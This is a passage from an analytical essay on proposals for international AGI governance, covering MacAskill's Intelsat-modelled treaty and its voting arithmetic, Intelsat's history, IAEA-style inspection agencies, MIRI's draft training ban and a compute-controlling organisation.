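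The companies that contributed the chips and the governments that sponsored them would probably have authority at first. Brundage wants decisions to stay widely shared even though the AI is in one place, and wants the most important ones to require more people's approval. A company or country with its own secret project might vote for delay just to catch up, so Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random. But the plan has no voting rules, and asking the public how much risk is acceptable doesn't give it a vote. Smaller developers and people in countries outside the project might have no vote at all. OpenAI had the same problem in 2023, when it called for an international agency like the IAEA. It wanted people around the world to set the limits for AI democratically, but did not know how to arrange that. Countries could instead settle the votes in a treaty before hiring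 a company to build the AI.

The early stages need little planning, since companies could increase their contributions gradually and stop if the project went badly. The later stages depend on engineers reaching the highest levels of security and safety before anyone else builds equally capable AI. If they can't, members will have to either wait, and possibly lose their lead, or go ahead without the safeguards.

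The project would not shut anyone out at first, and Brundage leaves open whether competing with it would later become illegal. Even without a ban, outsiders would learn less than they do now, because the project would take in ideas from around the world but share only some of its own.

Brundage asks how the members could wind the project down if it failed, but doesn't answer. In the early stages, a company could take back its chips. Later, the engineers would have spent years on a shared system, and the most valuable asset would be a single set of model weights. A company that left without a copy would lose access to the most advanced model, but if every departing company took one, the race would start again with all of them at that level.

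## Intelsat for AGI: a treaty organisation led by the United States

In January 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposed that the United States and eight allies sign a treaty, fund the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would decide most questions alone, and its allies would have a say in a short list of important ones. MacAskill would settle who has a vote before the work begins, whereas under Brundage's plan companies would start combining their work first.

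MacAskill took this division of power from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent than the atomic plan of 1946 because governments actually set it up. It was also more of a business than CERN, since its members invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

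In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted two of their suggestions, a Moon landing and a worldwide satellite communications system. The United States was already ahead in communications satellites, so the satellite system was likely to succeed quickly. It would also spread American influence in poor countries before the Soviet Union could spread its own.

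The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellite network, but the US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler equipment. AT&T's satellites would have orbited at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so its network would have needed more of them and much more expensive ground stations. The company also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries.

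The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, according to Forethought's history of Intelsat, by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, and had ordered the first satellite before there was any international agreement. Imposing the system on other countries would also have spoiled the propaganda victory.

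The United States kept the negotiations small and left out the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

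### The voting rules of 1964

The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. They counted international calls and some long-distance domestic ones, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share.

Hadshar and MacAskill give the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The first figure seems to be a slip. The treaty text in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0%, which fits the minimum better. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% of the total, so the original members' shares could shrink to 83% of their starting size:

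61.0% × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%, but 60.1% × 0.83 ≈ 49.9%.

With the lower figure, the United States could have lost its majority.

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority, but 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 points. Canada (3.75 points), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) together had only 8.5, so the United States also needed some European support for these decisions.

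After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about the first global network. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay the network but not stop it. As new members joined, the three countries' combined share could fall to about 7.1 points, and the United States would then have needed a fourth supporter.

The committee could not meet unless the members present, not counting the largest, held at least 8.5 points in total. In practice, it made most decisions unanimously.

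The United States had influence beyond its votes because COMSAT managed the system day to day. The other members had some protections. COMSAT needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000, members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, and a country could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The interim agreement came only two years after COMSAT was created, and a plan for a joint AGI project is unlikely to move much faster.

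### What the allies got later

The United States had obtained its majority by promising to renegotiate. Everyone expected the Europeans to catch up technologically and bargain from a stronger position the second time. The Americans accepted this because they cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for permanent arrangements to take effect. Talks opened in February 1969, but members didn't agree on a text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia suggested a compromise. The permanent treaty came into force in February 1973, three years late. The interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until then, so the delay prolonged American control.

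The new terms were much less favourable to Washington. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) limited each board member to 40% of the votes. COMSAT would lose its management role after a six-year transition, and each country would have one vote in a new assembly.

An important decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route, but it needed three other governors to block the second. On a board of 24, for instance, 21 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

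Members also gained more freedom to build satellites outside Intelsat. A country that wanted its own international system had to consult the assembly, which considered whether the system might cause Intelsat significant economic harm. But the assembly could only make recommendations, and the treaty did not cover systems used solely for national security. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The Soviet Union's rival organisation, Intersputnik, remained small.

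Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and because it had to charge everyone the same rates, it cut them in poor countries too. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States had less reason to support the organisation. The ORBIT Act of 2000 called for Intelsat's full privatisation, according to Hecker's (2005) testimony to Congress, *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*. Intelsat transferred its assets to its private successor on 18 July 2001, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

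*IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004), an opinion piece in the trade publication Satellite Today, complained that the Act had let the United States impose its will about public ownership on 145 other member countries. This probably exaggerates American power, since other rich countries had also stopped supporting the old arrangement. But it is a useful warning for an AGI treaty, because the country with the most important market can use its own laws to put pressure on an organisation, whatever the voting rules.

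### MacAskill's version

MacAskill would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and already have arrangements for exchanging secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Votes would depend on equity, meaning shares in the project:

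| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers who join later | 23% | Countries only |

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, despite its chip factories, to improve the chances that China will join, though Taiwan could join later under the name "Chinese Taipei". Intelsat faced a similar problem. Taiwan's government was a member until it withdrew in December 1976, and China joined the following August. But Taiwan has far more to offer an AGI project than it had for Intelsat, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of MacAskill's note, suggests that Taiwan might get cheaper shares in return for providing chip factories.

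The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. It would own the resulting models. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill also wants safeguards against an American takeover, including switches that let each founding country shut down the data centres and a way to divide the encrypted model weights among the founding countries.

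Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which is odd for a plan that is partly about safety. MacAskill accepts this because, like Brundage, he wants a lead long enough to allow a pause. He expects AI to eventually do most safety research, so he thinks a pause would be much more valuable once AI can do that research than it would be now. This is reasonable if the project does pause, but otherwise it will have left people less time to prepare.

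The project would also be hard to fund. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders and later buyers paid in proportion to their shares, and countries in good standing received theirs free, the United States would pay 52/90 of that, or about $580 billion. The other eight founders would together pay about $170 billion. A run ten times as large would cost about $10 trillion, and MacAskill doubts that governments would agree to it.

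### Terms for everyone else

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved them. A non-member could still be "in good standing" if it had verifiably kept to the limit and had not attacked members, including by hacking. It would receive part of the profits, paid access to the models the project chose to offer, and the right to trade in products developed by AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable.

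This is more generous than MAGIC, which planned sanctions for countries that stayed out. MacAskill's reason is partly that a country that expects to benefit has less reason to steal the weights or rush into a project of its own. But the promise about sovereignty would be hard to enforce against an organisation that had superintelligence.

The share of the profits would be small for most countries. Half of the 10% would be divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with a tenth of their combined population would get

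(5% ÷ 180) + (5% × 0.1) ≈ 0.53%.

That could still be an enormous amount of money if AGI did most of the world's work. But it would bring no influence, because a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Non-member countries would also lose the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft treaty defines as the H100 (the leading chip of 2023) or better. This would apply even to universities in countries that had obeyed every rule.

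MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. But he thinks this arrangement may be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international control, because he assumes the United States would not accept less power.

### When could the United States decide alone?

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which values and loyalties developers train into the AI, whether to put a model into use and whether to release its weights.

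If all of the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders have 15 between them, so it would need nearly all of their votes or some from countries that joined later. This is a stronger check than the one in the 1964 agreement.

But companies can buy part of the 23% and can't vote, and the proposal does not explain whether their shares still count towards the total. If they do not, and companies buy the whole 23%, the American share becomes

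52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

just over two-thirds. MacAskill does not make this calculation, and it depends on one possible reading of the rules. It also requires companies to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, which seems unlikely. However, the project would sell these shares in stages, so the United States would have the same 67.5% at the beginning if unsold shares did not count either.

The 10% of shares for non-member countries in good standing may carry no votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and does not offer it to non-members.

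| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' shares only | 77.6% | None |

If the United States had two-thirds of the votes, the only remaining check would be the requirement for the founders' agreement, which would still let any four of the eight allies block a major decision. But the draft treaty in an appendix to MacAskill's note omits this requirement. Under the draft, major decisions, including amendments, need only two-thirds of the vote share. On the reading above, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself, including the voting rules. The omission is probably an accident, since the main text states the requirement twice, but it would be a serious mistake in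 a real treaty.

The draft could also leave the smaller founders powerless if every share carried a vote. MacAskill encourages China to join and buy shares. If China bought all 23%, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders together, and China and the United States could pass any major decision with 75%. The founders' requirement would prevent that too.

The negotiators of 1964 had a simpler solution. They set the threshold for decisions at the largest member's votes plus a fixed number of points, so the United States always had to persuade someone else. MacAskill's treaty could use the same wording, for instance with the original 12.5 points, and would then depend much less on who bought the remaining shares.

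The list of major decisions also omits the start of a larger training run. It covers putting a model into use, but a model may become dangerous before anyone outside the project uses it. The allies would have some influence through a "responsible scaling policy", which would require stronger safeguards for more powerful AI and would need two-thirds of the votes to pass. If that policy were vague, continuing training would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone.

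### An agreement that is meant to be replaced

MacAskill proposes an interim treaty, like the 1964 Intelsat agreement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI and by 2045 at the latest. Members could therefore start work without first agreeing on how to govern a world with superintelligence.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also supports this, on the grounds that people will design better institutions once they have had longer to think and can use advanced AI to help. It recommends fixed voting shares in the meantime. If votes followed population, a country might gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had an equal vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed shares could become very unfair if populations changed a great deal.

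An interim treaty fits Scott's advice to planners, and they would have to get fewer things right in advance than under MAGIC. It is unclear whether the later negotiation would be fair.

The United States more or less kept its promise to share power in Intelsat because its allies' technology improved and they could eventually build satellites of their own. AGI might instead widen the American lead. If the project succeeded and the United States controlled its daily work, the country could be far stronger five years after signing the treaty than when it signed. Hadshar and MacAskill recognise that growing American dominance could make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control. It would also make any promise to share power later less reliable.

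The draft doesn't specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force, which preserved the American majority. An AGI treaty could reverse this incentive to delay by making the American share fall automatically, or the project's permission to train new models lapse, unless the members had agreed on permanent terms. The United States would probably dislike both rules, but without something similar, calling the terms "interim" would give the allies little protection.

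The draft also has no withdrawal clause. Intelsat's interim and permanent treaties both let members leave on three months' notice, and many members later used other satellite systems without leaving. A country that left the AGI project to build its own frontier models would lose its AI-related trade.

### Banning only the most dangerous training

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower monopoly. MacAskill criticises earlier proposals, including his own, for banning useful AI along with the dangerous kind. He is most worried about AI that can do AI research, because of how quickly it could lead to superintelligence. The project would therefore have the sole right to train a model only if two conditions were met:

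- The training run was above the compute threshold.
- Its aim was AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or help produce something potentially catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen.

Companies could train other large models, but the draft treaty would require them to get permission first. A riskier version of the proposal would let them train without permission, but they would break the law if the model could do the prohibited work.

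Few companies could afford training runs of this size, so MacAskill thinks the project could watch them closely. It could test models at regular intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. Violators might lose the right to train AI or go to prison. Law-abiding companies could still make large profits from other products.

Governments would also encourage useful kinds of AI with grants, prizes and promises to buy successful products. MacAskill would like systems that forecast events, analyse policies and help countries find agreements to be built before more dangerous systems. Some of these would be good for a rival country to have too, since an AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties helps both sides. The American government similarly used Intelsat in the 1960s to get geostationary satellites instead of the kind AT&T had planned.

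This would shut out far fewer developers than MAGIC would, leave companies outside the project with enough expertise to question its claims, and give them a reason to support the treaty. But one reader asked how anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research. MacAskill replies in the note that financial fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it.

The comparison with fraud works for a company that deliberately hides what it is doing, but it is less convincing for ordinary product development. Much of AI research consists of writing software, so a commercial model that is better at programming is also likely to be better at AI research. Courts can also punish fraud after it happens, whereas this rule is meant to prevent a model from being built. A regulator would probably have to restrict some of the most valuable commercial models or accept that outsiders could get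 quite close to the prohibited kind.

MacAskill concedes that the approach may prove too difficult. Regulators might overlook a dangerous capability, or someone might add a prohibited one to a permitted model with a little more training. He would accept slightly more danger from harmful AI in return for the benefits of useful AI, a trade-off that the MAGIC proposal would reject.

### A convention when AI reaches a threshold

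Another Forethought note proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI reaches a defined threshold. During that month, it would host a convention to write treaties for the period of very rapid progress that might follow. Governments could agree to this without founding an international project.

The threshold would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. A panel of leading experts would decide when it had been reached, guided by technical tests, investment figures and economic statistics. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI is seriously dangerous and before one country is much more powerful than the rest, but late enough for politicians to see what is coming and for AI to help with the drafting.

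Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights. The delegates would discuss limits on AI development, control of new weapons, claims to resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds. They might also agree to do all further AI development in a joint project. The United States would probably still have the final say.

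A date that everyone expects would make it easier for politicians to act and give researchers a reason to prepare drafts. A country with a lead of more than a month could also delay for a month and still be ahead. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could put pressure on the United States by agreeing to stop work if it broke its promise.

MacAskill discusses several ways the plan could fail. If progress took only days or weeks, the convention would come too late, though he considers that very unlikely. If the leading country were only slightly ahead, it might not dare to pause. The delay would also give rivals another month to steal the weights. Finally, the United States might soon become powerful enough to ignore the treaties it had signed. He replies that it might choose to honour them anyway, or that they could be made enforceable.

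One reader warned instead that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect slowly building dangers, or that the experts might announce one too early because AI had passed a few tests. The panel would be under great pressure in either direction, much like the committee that would decide under the draft treaty when AGI had arrived.

One month also looks far too short. Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on a permanent text about satellites, even though most of the technical questions were already settled. AI could speed up the drafting, but governments would still have to decide what they were willing to give up. MacAskill allows for an extension and thinks most of the work would happen beforehand, as it often does before a country adopts a new constitution; if so, the preparation matters more than the pause. He says the most compelling alternative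 to his plan is to write substantive rules as soon as possible. Governments could begin that without waiting for a threshold.

### Would the United States join?

MacAskill's basic argument is that the United States would give up very little. According to Forethought's introduction to the series, other countries would have meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions. In exchange, the United States would share the costs with them and get a monopoly on AGI, which it would largely control. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help, as might American researchers who did not want to work for a purely national project.

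Chips are a stronger reason for the United States to involve its allies. In the 1960s it depended on them for ground stations and radio frequencies, but not for satellites. Today it relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for most of the manufacturing. A treaty could give the project priority for chips, lead these companies to expand, and deny their best products to countries that broke the rules.

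The allies could also threaten to withhold the machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. MacAskill's model for a rival project is Airbus, which European countries founded partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners, and which now has most of the market. He even mentions cyberattacks and war. He accepts that such threats look far-fetched now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed they were about to lose all their power.

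This gives American leaders different reasons to sign, depending on what they expect from AI. If they think it will be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost will matter most. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will tolerate much larger costs, and the allies' threats will be more believable. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to hold the first view.

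The United States has good reasons to refuse. AGI would be much more useful to its armed forces than communications satellites were, so sharing it would be riskier. American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellites, and similar rules could hinder an AGI project more. Private companies own nearly all the relevant chips, whereas governments paid for much of the early satellite research. Negotiations could also be slower, because the allies' stronger position would give them more reason to hold out for a better deal than the Europeans had in 1964.

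The United States committed itself to a joint satellite system before consulting its partners, because cooperation was part of the Cold War victory it wanted. An American government may not have the same motive to cooperate on AGI.

MacAskill argues that the United States might agree to the plan because its terms are not very demanding. This is the plan's main selling point but also its main weakness, since less demanding terms would restrain the United States less. The country has most reason to reject the safeguards that would restrain it most. In the newsletter version, MacAskill concedes that it might not accept a shutdown switch under foreign control, and offers a weaker alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

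Even weak terms might be better for the allies than an American project in which they have no vote, because the terms would give them a veto over the AI's loyalties and over the release of its weights. MacAskill admits that the comparison is less favourable if the alternative is well-regulated private development.

MacAskill has become less sure of the proposal since he wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make their AI do what people want. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. He doesn't plan to continue this research, and published the notes mainly so that a detailed design would exist if some event suddenly made governments want one.

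## An agency modelled on the IAEA: inspection, licensing or control of the chips

MAGIC, Brundage's joint project and MacAskill's treaty would each create a body that builds AI. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would, in its basic form, only check AI work done by others. But many people who ask for an "IAEA for AI" want an agency much more powerful than the IAEA. In the strongest version, the agency would control most AI chips, and nobody could build advanced AI outside its sites.

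### What the IAEA can and cannot do

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Each country declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors compare its records with what they find. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that the IAEA monitors over 700 facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. By June 2025, 144 countries had also accepted wider inspections, in which the agency looks for undeclared material and may interview staff.

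If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it has on Iran and North Korea. The agency cannot fine a country, close a plant or forbid a new one. The great-power veto that Baruch opposed still applies in the Council, and Russia used it to block action over Syria's chemical weapons.

The IAEA also depends on what governments tell it. Foreign intelligence helped it investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb.

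A close copy of this system would have a serious gap, because the treaty lets the five official nuclear powers keep their weapons and makes inspections voluntary for them. The equivalent for AI would exempt the United States and China, whose developers most need inspection.

### OpenAI's proposal and the calls in Delhi

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely they used a model and set the level of security around it.

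The power to limit a model's use goes beyond anything the IAEA can do. The proposal was otherwise modest. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would still decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies would adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and then individual countries would enforce them. The statement did not explain what would happen to a country that ignored the agency.

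OpenAI also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a project that absorbed many of them, or everyone could agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how much AI improved each year. OpenAI's November 2026 call for shared limits resembles the second option but does not include an agency to enforce them.

Altman returned to the idea in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), he said that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate AI regulation. NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* also quotes his warning that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

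IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that Demis Hassabis wanted both a CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the IAEA before the British summit of 2023. Lokmat Times' *AI most transformative tech of human history; Summit comes at critical moment* (2026) reports that in Delhi he called for international dialogue as a first step. Statements like these show that the heads of leading companies accept international oversight in principle. They are weak evidence that the companies would accept a particular agency, because supporting an agency is easy when nobody has specified its powers.

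### Red lines first, inspectors later

Some of the critics who see a CERN for AI as a distraction want governments to agree on "red lines" first and set up an inspectorate afterwards. A red line is a ban on a particular capability or use, such as AI that can carry out major cyberattacks on its own. These critics think safety suffers more from a lack of political will and enforcement than from a lack of research. Bans are also easier to explain to the public than an agency. The organisers of a global petition for red lines left out an "IAEA for AI" mainly because they expected to win more support without it.

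The approach has some momentum. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable. There are also precedents for filling in the details later. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added specific controls two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The EU passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold.

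Nuclear history is a poor precedent for agreeing on a ban before creating an inspectorate, though supporters of that order cite it. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the main ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of banning weapons before arranging inspections. It came into force in 1975 and still has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it while running a secret weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people, and Western governments learned the programme's true size only from defectors. A treaty on AI could reduce this risk by setting a date for inspections to start and letting members suspend their obligations if inspections had not started by then.

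Inspectors enforcing red lines would probably also need a compute threshold to decide which training runs to watch, because they could not test a model's capabilities before it was trained.

### A ban that two governments would run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, would let inspectors block a training run before it begins. Its 2025 draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC, but exempts no laboratory. The main exceptions are for activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

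A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and use only approved techniques. It would also need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing AI models, while inspectors checked that they were not secretly training new ones. Large data centres could stay where they were.

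MIRI chose the number 16 partly because of how long a hidden group of chips would take to break the rules. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them perform

16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

These chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. However, at the rate of progress that would erode MAGIC's threshold, fewer than two chips could do the same job after two years. This is a large part of why the draft limits research.

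MIRI thinks governments could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects groups of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Nobody could therefore reliably enforce the limit of 16 chips at first.

An executive council would govern the treaty. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. Together they could amend the treaty without any other country's consent. In its draft, MIRI argues that no agreement would work without these two countries, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster.

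But the arrangement, like the IAEA, is weakest at inspecting suspected secret sites. Such an inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model for these inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

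MIRI instead proposes that both powers rely on their own intelligence agencies and that members offer asylum to whistleblowers. If members found a violation and sanctions failed, any of them could take "protective actions", from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation. The council would judge afterwards whether the attack had been proportionate, but the United States or China could again block a ruling against itself. Smaller countries would face the same threat of force but have no vote on the council.

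MIRI concedes that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. It argues that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer. It accepts that governments are not ready to sign the treaty, and suggests starting with hotlines and voluntary disclosure between the United States and China. These steps would be useful even if the rest of the treaty never followed.

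### An organisation that holds the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. This organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few secure sites and supervise all AI research above a compute threshold. The threshold would fall as methods became more efficient, bringing more research under its supervision.

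The organisation would develop the most advanced AI and monitor all its interactions with the outside world. Member countries could use this AI for approved purposes and would receive computing power according to their population and needs. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for a few tasks, mainly making AI safer and building defences against its misuse.

The strategy copies its decision-making from the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s. Member governments would appoint the leaders for fixed terms. A strong executive could act quickly, but a parliament could dismiss it. The members would also vote on penalties, and harsher penalties would need larger majorities. Denying a country the best models would take fewer votes than cutting off its computing power.

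The Coal and Steel Community is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its executive regulated the mines and steelworks but left them with their owners, whereas the new organisation would control the chips themselves. The Community's treaty also expired after 50 years. The new organisation is supposed to return some computing power to its members as the situation becomes more stable, but the strategy sets no date for this.

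One country, or the organisation's own managers, might take control of the organisation, so the strategy lets a large minority of members order a pause in AI development against its wishes. A minority, suggested to be about 30% of members, could also switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a country could attack the data centres with missiles. The sites would be far from cities so that an attack killed fewer people.

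The protection the switch offers depends heavily on its voting threshold. If shutting down the chips takes a share *t* of the votes, a captured organisation and its allies can block a shutdown once they hold more than 1 − *t*. They would need over 70% of the votes if the threshold were 30%, but only a little over 40% if it were 60%. The strategy allows for a threshold above half, which would remove most of the protection. However, a threshold as low as 30% would let that share of members demand concessions by threatening to turn off AI that everyone else relied on.

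The switch also has to work against the organisation's wishes. Its engineers would have physical access to the chips and help from the world's best AI, so they might be able to disable the switch. Missiles do not depend on the organisation's cooperation, but few countries could use them against a distant, well-defended site, so most members would rely, as a last resort, on another country's willingness to start a war. An attack might also come too late, after someone had copied the model weights.

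The proposed way of creating this organisation is also dangerous. France and Britain would warn that they might respond to uncontrolled AI development elsewhere with pressure that could escalate to missile strikes. The strategy's author is unsure whether this approach would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, since the plan is meant to reduce the risk of war.

### Where inspection becomes monopoly

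| | Who may build | Can the body stop a project? | Who controls the key materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear energy) | Countries and companies | No | Countries and companies |
| OpenAI's 2023 agency | Companies | It can limit a model's use | Companies |
| MIRI's draft | Nobody above the limit | Yes, before training | Private owners, under inspection |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | The organisation, above a threshold | Yes | Mostly the organisation |

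Licensing is compatible with competition if the agency must approve every developer that passes published tests, and if someone independent can overturn a refusal. Without those limits, the agency decides how many developers there will be, and it could refuse all of them or all but one.

MIRI's draft has neither limit for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can refuse a project without giving a reason, and disputes go to the council on which the inspectors' governments sit. The United States and China could approve each other's projects and refuse everyone else's, giving them a joint monopoly on training at that scale.

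A government can acquire this kind of power before it has rules for using it, as happened in the United States in 2026. According to Axios, an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

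Control of the chips gives an agency more power than licensing because a company with its own chips can break the rules and hope to escape notice, whereas one that depends on the agency's chips cannot start without the agency's approval. How much power the agency gains depends on whether it is the only owner. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, but this gives it little power because countries can buy fuel elsewhere.

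An agency that only inspects has no project of its own to protect, so it avoids the conflict of interest that MAGIC and the Multi-Sovereign organisation would have.

### What governments are asking for

Governments are seeking much less than OpenAI proposed in 2023. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of it. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

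- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes for an agreement under Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

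The announcement includes no new international agency, compute threshold or penalty. The guardrail on independent experts could become real inspection only if developers had to let the experts in. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help. He is also offering its expertise to other countries, which might make it an informal inspectorate. Other governments may hesitate to rely on a British body, even though Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker since September (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

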